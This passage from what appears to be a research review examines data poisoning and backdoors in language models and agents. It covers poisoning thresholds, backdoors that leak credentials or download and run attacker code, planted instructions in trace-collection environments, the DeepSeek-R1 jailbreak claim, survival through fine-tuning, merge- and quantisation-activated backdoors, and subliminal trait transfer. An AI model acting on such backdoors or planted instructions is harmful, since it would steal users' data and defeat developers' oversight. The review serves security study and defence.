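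If the required number stays constant, attacks become easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to plant the same amount of text. But the number depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter agent to send the user's credentials to an outsider once the system date reached 2026, while still doing the user's task. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if it appeared in at least 90% of triggered conversations, each tried once. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often was with about 1,000 or more.

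Near that boundary, four runs with the same numbers of examples but different random seeds ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The share of poison also affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved in at most 2% of conversations without the trigger. When they did outnumber the clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. An attacker who supplies too much poison may therefore make the backdoor easier to notice.

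Banerjee and Aarne cite the 250-document result as a sign that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. That claim goes well beyond the experiment, whose largest model had 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Researchers have begun to study more complex behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests backdoors in agents with poison below 0.1% of the pretraining corpus. Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training data, so their threshold applies to the poisoned documents that remain after filtering.

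### When the share matters

A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything has no trigger to set the poison apart from clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this kind of damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, ε. They defined the damage, Δ, as the proportional increase in perplexity on clean text compared with a model trained in the same way without poison. In their training runs it roughly followed a power law:

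Δ ≈ C ε^a

The exponent a determines how much dilution helps. If a developer cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 when a = 2, 100 when a = 1, and only 10 when a = ½.

Under standard smoothness assumptions, the exponent a should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss is nearly flat near the best weights, so this move raises the loss in proportion to ε². The measured exponents were generally not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

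To explain this, the researchers analysed a simplified form of linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The probability that an example is larger than t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. The learner clips values above a limit τ. Raising τ keeps more of the useful information but gives each poisoned example more influence, and the best limit balances these two effects.

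When each feature appears in only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. The damage is then K τ^(−q) + C₀ ε τ², where K and C₀ are constants, and the best choice of τ makes it proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). When clean examples are plentiful, they dilute the poison on every feature. The damage is then proportional to (A τ^(−(q−1)) + B ε τ)², where A and B are constants, and the best τ makes it proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so diluting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold when clean examples are scarce and a hundredfold when they are plentiful.

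This does not contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, because Halder and colleagues measured general quality and used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. It suggests that more clean data is a better defence against sabotage than against a backdoor, though how much better is uncertain for real language models. The exact results are for the regression problem, and extending them to language models requires further assumptions. Halder and colleagues also warn that the observed law may not hold for very small shares of poison.

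### Bought and generated data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and a single supplier may provide a large part of one. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied the data used to train agents. These data consist of traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. They identified three points where an attacker could compromise the process:

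- a supplier sells or publishes traces that contain poison;
- a supplier releases a base model that already has a backdoor;
- an attacker tampers with a website or tool that the developer's own agent visits while it collects traces.

In each case the attacker wanted the finished agent to leak private information when it met a trigger.

The threshold for poisoned traces was very sharp. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 traces of an agent using tools in an online shop, and tested it three times on each of 115 tasks. With 40 poisoned samples, the agent never leaked anything. With 80 it leaked data in 1.02% of attempts, and with 100 in 97.13%. They also trained a web-browsing agent on about 45,000 samples. The smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect was 225, and 454 produced a success rate of 99.1%, averaged over two attempts at each of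 165 tasks. A developer that removes half the poisoned samples from its data might therefore stop an attack or make no noticeable difference, depending on how many there were to begin with.

These experiments don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data, because the clean dataset stayed the same size in each setting. The web agent needed more poisoned samples than the shop agent but a smaller percentage, so neither figure from one task applies to the other. Success also depended on the trigger. When 5% of the web data was poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary accessibility text worked in 98.2% of attempts, but a random-looking string of the same length worked in only 8.4%. Larger models were no safer in the shop setting, where 200 poisoned samples made a three-billion-parameter model leak information in 47% of attempts and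 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters do so in more than 99%.

The third point of compromise is the environment in which training data is generated, so the attacker does not need to supply any data. Developers often let a capable "teacher" agent explore websites or tools and then train a cheaper "student" on its traces. An attacker who controls one of those sites or tools can plant an instruction there that tells the teacher to leak information. Whenever the teacher follows the instruction, the leak enters the trace as though it were a normal step in the task, and the developer then trains the student to copy it.

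In the experiments, this tampering affected 200 of 4,000 shop traces and 1,242 of 54,000 web traces. When the resulting students encountered the planted instruction again, they leaked information in 100% and 91.65% of attempts, respectively. Boisvert and colleagues checked whether this was just *prompt injection*, an attack in which text that an agent reads at work hijacks its behaviour. Without the poisoned training, the same instruction succeeded in 17% and 41% of attempts, so the training made the attack much more reliable.

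A developer would have had little reason to suspect the data, because fine-tuning on it raised the shop agent's task completion rate from 22.6% to 43.8%. Most of what the agent learned was useful. The software firm that buys programming exercises for its coding agent could see a similar improvement and conclude that it had bought a good dataset.

Automatic screening did not help much either. Of four models designed to detect harmful content, none found more than 8% of the bad samples in traces that a supplier had poisoned directly, and the most sensitive one also flagged 51.8% of the harmless shop traces. AprielGuard, one of the four, did better on the traces from tampered websites, catching 69.3% with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 poisoned samples, above the 225 that had some effect in the earlier test. The two tests used different triggers, so the comparison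 is rough.

### The DeepSeek-R1 claim

All these results come from laboratories. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The best-known claim of such an attack since then involves DeepSeek-R1 and Pliny the Liberator's code repositories, and Banerjee and Aarne treat that claim as established fact.

Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a 2025 blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, and Pliny also wrote the planted text. The post describes a prompt that named Pliny's account and asked R1 to research his work and free itself from its restrictions. According to the post, R1 complied without a live internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that it must have learned about the jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) from Pliny's repository during training. They add that a participant in an online discussion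 in July 2024 had predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

The post does not show that DeepSeek's training data included the repository, though this is quite plausible for a popular public repository. It has even less evidence that the repository caused the failure. The post was written without access to the training data and reports no control test, such as the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's.

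Such a test would have been useful because DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak anyway. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports that three other techniques worked at significant rates and required little or no expertise. R1 might also have gone along with the request because its training data included news stories and social media posts about Pliny.

A similar case at about the same time had a different cause. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* covers a jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, which some observers described as data poisoning. Pliny himself said that it worked through the model's search tool, which found text he had put online months earlier. A security researcher quoted in the article classified it as indirect prompt injection. If R1 had no internet connection, search cannot explain its behaviour,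 but the post is the only evidence that R1 was offline.

The claim is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with weak support. DeepSeek could test it by searching its training data for the repository and retraining a smaller model without the repository's text. Outsiders could at least check whether R1 can complete distinctive passages from the repository, and whether Pliny's name works better than an invented one.

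## Whether an implanted behaviour survives further training

A poisoned model is usually trained further. A developer that unknowingly pretrained on planted text then fine-tunes the model on data it has checked, and a customer who downloads a backdoored model may train it again. If this later training reliably removed backdoors, poisoned web text would matter much less.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

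Suppose a coding model writes insecure code whenever a certain comment appears in a file, and normal code otherwise. A developer fine-tunes it on thousands of solved programming tasks, none of which contains the comment. The model makes much the same errors on those tasks as a model without the implanted behaviour, so training corrects it in much the same way. The data contains no examples of the correct response to the comment.

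The corrections can still affect the backdoor by accident, because the same weights serve many purposes. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a first-order approximation. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the malicious response to the trigger, and let L_c be the loss on clean data. One step of clean training with step size η changes the backdoor loss to roughly

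L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (∇L_b · ∇L_c)

Each gradient ∇L lists how fast that loss changes as each weight increases. If the dot product of the two gradients is zero, the step does not affect the backdoor. If it is negative, clean training raises L_b and weakens the backdoor, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens it. Survival therefore depends on how strong the backdoor was initially and how much clean training weakens it. When the researchers compared models that differed in one of these factors but were roughly equal in the other, a stronger initial backdoor and less weakening from clean training were each associated with better survival.

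Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because it acts only on answers the model produces during training. If none of the tasks contains the trigger, the model will almost never produce the malicious answer, so the grading software has nothing to penalise.

### How backdoors fade

Clean training weakens many backdoors, and it works fastest when the examples contradict the planted response. Souly and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which they had planted their English-to-German backdoor. Fine-tuning the model on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to below 30%. In their 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 2,000 such examples cut it almost to zero. The examples did not need to include the trigger, because they countered the response itself. But the researchers had to know that the hidden behaviour involved answering in German, which a developer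 with a poisoned model would not know.

Backdoors fade more slowly and less predictably without such examples. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the backdoor's success rate declined gradually. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the last. They had mixed the poison into the training batches in three ways, all of which produced nearly perfect success at first. The backdoors then faded at different rates, and one that initially faded faster than another had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps. A high success rate just after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

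Enough clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor almost completely. In another of their experiments, all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning, and the backdoor's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for simple backdoors in small models that classify the sentiment of text. After clean fine-tuning, the success rate was 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

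Whether a backdoor survives also depends on which weights the later training changes. The BadNets backdoor survived more easily because the user retrained only the final layers. An adapter may suppress a backdoor while it is attached, but it changes none of the base model's weights, so removing the adapter restores the backdoor.

### Early tests of persistence

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, made persistence a prominent question in AI safety. The researchers fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to have backdoors, including one that made it insert vulnerabilities into code, and then gave it ordinary safety training. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models. Zhan and colleagues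 report that the code backdoor also survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards, which Hubinger's team thought might be noise or a result of improved ability.

The experiment had an important limitation for supply-chain security. Hubinger's team implanted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and an outsider who can only post text on the web has no such access. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, raised this objection and ran the first test with poison in the pretraining data. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tested four planted behaviours:

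- producing gibberish after a trigger;
- repeating the private contents of the prompt after a trigger;
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger;
- favouring one product over another, or stating a false fact, with no trigger at all.

Every implanted behaviour except compliance with harmful requests persisted. The researchers counted a behaviour as persisting if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts, and it still had a clear effect when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

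The failure of the compliance backdoor fits the account of overwriting above. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their poison from a public safety dataset, then used preferred answers from the same dataset in the clean training. The model was therefore trained on safe answers to very similar requests. Another possible explanation is that the models were too weak to give a coherent harmful answer. They had only about 5% of the training that the full version of their architecture receives, and they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

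Later research has confirmed the main finding that poison in pretraining data can still affect a model after clean training. It has also shown that persistence varies more than either paper suggested, depending on how the attacker writes the poison and what the attacker wants it to teach.

### An agent trained on poisoned web text

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, the planted behaviour made the agent respond to a trigger by running a command that downloaded a program from the attacker's server and executed it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so one fixed command would allow many different attacks.

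The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands, using three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

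The researchers used two kinds of trigger. The *ordinary-string* trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in a request from someone who worked there. The *rare-string* trigger was a run of unusual punctuation marks that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. They collected 32 answers to each of about 1,000 requests per trigger. The table shows averages over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

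| After this stage | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The clean fine-tuning made the backdoor much more visible. Before fine-tuning, the model had not learned the conversation format used in the test, so it rarely turned what it had absorbed into a command. A developer who tested only the base model could easily have missed the backdoor. Across the three runs, the any-of-32 figure for the ordinary string after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%.

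The figures hardly changed in the last two stages, but those stages were small. Preference training took about 25 minutes, compared with nearly eight hours for supervised fine-tuning. These results don't show what would happen in a commercial model that goes through far more reinforcement learning.

The any-of-32 figures count a request as a success if at least one of its 32 answers contained the command. They reasonably measure what an attacker could achieve over many uses, since one success may be enough. The single-attempt figures better measure the risk each time an agent meets the trigger. Comparing the two shows that successes were concentrated in a small share of the requests. If every rare-string request had a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, about 44% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

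The researchers tested the ordinary-looking trigger and the rare one on different kinds of task, so their results are not evidence that the first is nine times as effective as the second. The requests containing the ordinary string asked the agent to set up software, sometimes with a remote script, so downloading and running something was a natural response. The requests containing the rare string were for unrelated jobs such as searching log files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloads or installation.

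The clean controls were mostly good. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, no poisoned model produced the malicious command at any stage after pretraining. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed or replaced, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. Models trained without poison never produced it, even when the trigger was present. However, the researchers report no test of the set-up requests with a neutral file path, so it is hard to tell how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name and how much on being asked to set something up.

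Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the poison. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After all the training, the agents poisoned with the more effective type of document chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent. They got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

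The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a description of how a system worked. The researchers also tried Zhang and colleagues' method, in which each document imitates a conversation where the behaviour occurs. With that method, any-of-32 success at the end of training was only 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of response more easily than a stated fact, which the model can use in many situations. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

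A share of 0.1% is also a large amount of poison, roughly 500,000 documents here. An attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to insert that many through web comments, at the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. Zhang and colleagues calculated that timed edits to Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of a corpus, but they assumed Wikipedia made up 4.3% of it, a far larger share than in Dolma 3.

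Smaller numbers of documents had much weaker effects. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts, based on one training run. With 250 documents, which were enough to make models produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, neither trigger ever worked after the clean training.

### Whether larger models keep more

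In the agent study, final success with the ordinary string rose from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7% as the models grew. Graf and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend when they fine-tuned their models on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the preference it had learned from planted comments, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Both results are for 0.1% poison, but the experiments differed in almost every other way.

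| | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A command after a trigger | A preference between two companies, no trigger |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Pretraining data | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Clean training | Supervised, preference and reinforcement | Supervised only |
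| Measure | Requests with the command in any of 32 answers | Comparisons where the attacker's choice was more probable |

The absence of a trigger is probably the most important difference. A question about two companies resembles many ordinary questions, so training on clean conversations can easily change how the model answers it. A command tied to a trigger is less like anything in the clean data. Larger models may adapt more thoroughly to clean examples, which would erase a general preference but not a behaviour that those examples never involve. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

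The studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the same model before and after fine-tuning. At 65 million parameters, the planted comments had increased the preference for the attacker's choice by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning. At 1.3 billion, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The remaining effect clearly declines with model size, but the exact share left in the largest models is uncertain because there were only 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of two or three points amounts to one or two answers.

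The agent study cannot provide a comparable share because the base models could not yet show the behaviour properly. Success was already much higher in the larger models after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages changed it little at any size. The larger models may have kept more of what they had learned, or learned more from the same poison.

Even within the agent study, the trend is less regular than the main results suggest. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, final any-of-32 success was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These figures count against the researchers' claim that success rises with size in every configuration, but they do not refute the trend, because each comes from a single run and the larger models read more clean text.

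Other studies of model size are just as mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to leak their prompts but saw no clear effect of size on the other behaviours. *Sleeper Agents* reported more persistence in larger models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, backdoors planted with BadEdit, which changes weights directly, also lasted better in larger models, though BadEdit's success rate was only about 50%. A developer can't safely assume that a large model will lose a triggered backdoor during clean training, and there is no reliable rule for predicting how much of one will remain.

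### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A firm that downloads a base model and fine-tunes it for its own work does the same kind of clean training, usually with less data than the original developer. Zhan and colleagues tested this with three Qwen coding models. They first gave each model a backdoor that made it send stored credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared. Then, acting as an unsuspecting customer, they trained each model as a software-engineering agent, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on solved tasks followed by reinforcement learning.

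Before this training, the backdoor worked in all 100 test situations, each tried once. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its success to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 7%, 20% and 8%, so this stage removed almost nothing. Boisvert and colleagues had found the same when they trained compromised agents on clean tasks. In a second test, with the trigger at the first possible point in the task, success in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The researchers do not know what caused this difference of six situations.

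A fall from 100% to 7% is a real improvement for the customer, but an agent may meet the same trigger many times. At 7% per encounter, the chance of at least one success in ten independent encounters is about 52%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, further fine-tuning on the same data reduced the success rate again but not to zero.

These figures are for an attacker who made no effort to help the backdoor last. Zhan and colleagues also refined the compromised models before release to strengthen the backdoor and make clean training conflict with it less. This attacker knew what kind of agent the customer was building but had none of the customer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, refinement raised the backdoor's success rate after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and the rate was 76% after reinforcement learning. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the rate after fine-tuning rose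 from 7% to 37% and ended at 36%. The refined 3-billion-parameter model had lower rates, at 21% and then 22%.

Fine-tuning should therefore weaken a crude backdoor, and it may remove a behaviour that the customer can identify and train against. The customer cannot rely on it to remove an unknown behaviour, particularly if the supplier planned for fine-tuning. It is also hard for the customer to tell how well fine-tuning has worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Better performance on real tasks does not show whether the backdoor has weakened. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor improved from 6.7% to 9.0% on a set of software problems, while the backdoor's success rate stayed at 20%.

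The largest model did show one warning sign, a drop in performance before the customer had trained it. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the same problems, but the copy with the backdoor solved only 6.7%. A customer who compared the download with the original developer's published results would have had good reason to reject it, although a more careful attacker might have avoided the drop.

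## How derived models inherit a compromise

Besides fine-tuning, people make new models from old ones by attaching adapters, merging several models, quantising a model, or training one model on text generated by another (distillation). An adapter adds its changes to whatever the base model already contains. Merging keeps a fraction of every parent, quantisation shifts nearly every weight slightly, and distillation need not copy any weights. A compromise that survives one of these operations may fade in another, and some compromises have no effect until one of these operations takes place.

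### Adapters and merged models

Most adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Training leaves the base model's weight matrix W₀ alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted model then uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

where the rank r sets how thin the matrices are and α scales the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it stores only 65,536 numbers.

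*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter, despite its small size, by poisoning its training data. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and according to the same paper, users often merge them into a base model after a quick check at most.

The most common way to merge whole models treats each one as the base model plus a difference:

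W_merged = W_base + λ₁(W₁ − W_base) + λ₂(W₂ − W_base) + …

The person merging the models chooses the coefficients λ. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a backdoored model and 0.46 in a clean one. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52, so only a quarter of the malicious change of 0.08 remains. But if the clean model never changed this weight and the backdoored model's coefficient is 1, the merged weight is 0.58 and the whole change remains. An attacker can also multiply the malicious difference by four before release, which makes the backdoored weight 0.82. Merging that model with the first clean one, with both coefficients at 0.5, gives 0.64, which is further from the base than the 0.58 the attacker needed.

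Researchers have observed all three outcomes in real models. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) measured dilution in adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A backdoor that produced a chosen object worked in 99.8% of triggered tests with one adapter and 91.6% with four stacked. The success rate of a backdoor that imposed a style fell further, from 81.4% to 65.5%. Stacking more adapters also made their legitimate functions worse, which limits dilution's usefulness as a defence.

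A malicious adapter can avoid being diluted in a merge if the other adapter changes different weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, tested this with an attack called LoRATK. The useful adapter changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and the malicious one changed only the feed-forward layers between them. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters refused 98–99% of 99 jailbreak prompts before the merge and 9–10% afterwards. Its accuracy on the useful task changed by about one percentage point or less, so a user who checked only that accuracy would have missed the attack. The survey also tested a Llama model, but that model refused at most 2% of the prompts before the merge, so it had almost no safety training to lose.

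*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) explains that a backdoor trained with LoRA tends to be weak after merging, and that LoBAM, a 2024 attack on image classifiers, compensates by amplifying the difference between the backdoored and clean models. The paper used an amplification factor of four in its own tests. It also describes BadMerging, the first attack designed for merging, which trains the backdoor to work across a wide range of merging coefficients, so the attacker does not need to know which ones the victim will choose.

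In all these attacks the malicious parent is already compromised, and a good enough test could in principle find the backdoor before anyone merges the model. More recent attacks remove that opportunity. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that appear safe separately but become unsafe when combined. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that also requires a trigger. Its malicious version of Qwen-3.5-9B never complied with harmful test requests, even when the trigger was present. After a merge with OmniCoder-9B, a model specialised in programming, it complied with 91.7% to 95.8% of triggered requests at every coefficient tested between 0.4 and 1.4. Without the trigger, it complied with at most 1.7%.

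Those results cover one pair of models and one merging method, and the researchers judged compliance by keywords, which can misclassify answers. Still, even an auditor who knew the trigger would have found nothing by trying it on the malicious parent, and would have had to test the merged model instead.

### A model that changes when it is rounded

An ordinary backdoor will probably survive quantisation, because quantisation tools try to keep a model's outputs close to the original's. More surprisingly, quantisation can also activate a hidden behaviour, so that a model behaves well at full precision but badly once somebody rounds its weights.

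Suppose a 4-bit format can store the values 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in some part of the model. Quantisation rounds every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 to 0.30, and that range is the weight's rounding interval. An attacker first trains a model to misbehave, and one of its weights ends up at 0.27. The attacker then trains the model to behave well again but keeps each weight within its rounding interval, and this one moves to 0.34. Anyone who tests the full-precision model sees the good behaviour. But quantisation rounds 0.34 to 0.30, just as it would have rounded 0.27. If the same is true of the other weights, the quantised copy is identical to a quantised copy of the malicious model.

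An honest volunteer who quantises the model for others completes the attack without knowing, so the attacker doesn't need to do it. The rounding acts as the trigger, so the user's prompt doesn't need to contain one.

Researchers had shown this by 2024 for simple formats, where an attacker can calculate each interval exactly. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the "k-quant" formats used in most GGUF files, which are harder to attack. These formats divide the weights into small blocks, and the software searches for the grid of stored values that best fits each block, so changing one weight can shift the grid for the others in its block.

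The researchers solved this by using a narrower range that would usually leave the result of rounding unchanged. Each weight could move only between its value in the malicious model and the value it would have after rounding, which in the example is from 0.27 to 0.30. They also froze the weights with the most influence on the grid, including the largest and smallest in each block. This left roughly 75–82% of the weights free to move, which was enough to hide the bad behaviour at full precision.

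Researchers tested an attack on three models in nine GGUF formats. The quantised versions misbehaved more often than the full-precision versions, with headline differences of 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. At full precision, the compromised models matched or beat the originals on benchmarks. One malicious model could target all nine formats at once, so switching between them would not protect a user. At the time, Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 models in these formats.

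Egashira and colleagues called for defences, and testing the quantised file itself is more useful than repeating the quantisation and comparing the files. The later paper *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* points out that the person who made the copy did nothing wrong, so an honest rebuild produces the same bad file. An attack that needs no trigger in the prompt should be easier to find than most, provided the tests cover the right behaviour. The software firm with the coding agent could check the security of code written by its 4-bit copy, but would learn little from the developer's tests of the 16-bit original. An attacker could presumably also make the behaviour depend on a trigger, which would make such tests much less reliable.

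### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation transfers behaviour through a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher writes insecure code and a student model trains on that code, the student will learn to write insecure code too. A developer can try to filter out the bad examples, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a trait can pass to the student even when the training data is unrelated to it.

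In their best-known experiment, the researchers used a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) to tell a teacher model that it loved a particular animal. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists. The student started as a copy of the same model and never saw the instruction, but it often named the teacher's animal as its favourite.

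In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per dataset and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. With the best adapter rank for Qwen2.5-7B's standard prompt, the share of that model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. A simplified version goes as follows. The teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and further training moves the teacher by a small amount δ. On any given input, the teacher's output changes by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how fast each output changes as each weight changes. The student then takes one training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If the loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs and the step size is η, the student's weights change by

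Δθ = η Jᵀ J δ

The dot product of this change with the teacher's own change is

δ · Δθ = η ‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the teacher's output has changed. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the input was about. If δ was a training step that made the teacher fonder of wolves, then to a first approximation the student becomes fonder of them too.

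The proof covers only the first training step from a shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof does not guarantee alignment in later steps, particularly if the teacher has moved far from that point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the alignment persisted in an experiment with handwritten digits. The proof also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but the wolf-loving teacher had only received an instruction.

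In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for traits that a teacher model gets from its instructions. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Fine-tuning on number sequences the teacher generated gave the student a similar vector, and reversing that change removed more than half of the trait. This also helps explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others do not. For four of the animals they tested in Qwen, adding the vector directly did not change the model's preferences, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

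A student model can inherit a backdoor from its teacher in the same way as a harmless trait like a fondness for wolves. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and then trained a student on number lists from that teacher. The lists included neither the trigger nor any French. The student still answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. With names the teacher had not been trained on, the figure was 20.2%.

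The researchers trained that student on the teacher's 32 most probable choices at each position, which gave it more information than the lists alone. A company distilling its own model has this information, but the buyer of a dataset usually has only the text. The researchers also transferred the backdoor through text alone, using a steered teacher and 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. Distillation can therefore remove most of a backdoor, but filtering out every mention of its trigger and response does not guarantee that none of it will remain.

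### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too unstable to be a dependable channel. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the standard prompt it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% without it. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

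Adapters are a standard way to customise a model, so the word "artifact" in their title is less reassuring than it sounds. Full fine-tuning does not always prevent transfer either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed it in Pythia-160M, a small research model, though only with a suitable learning rate.

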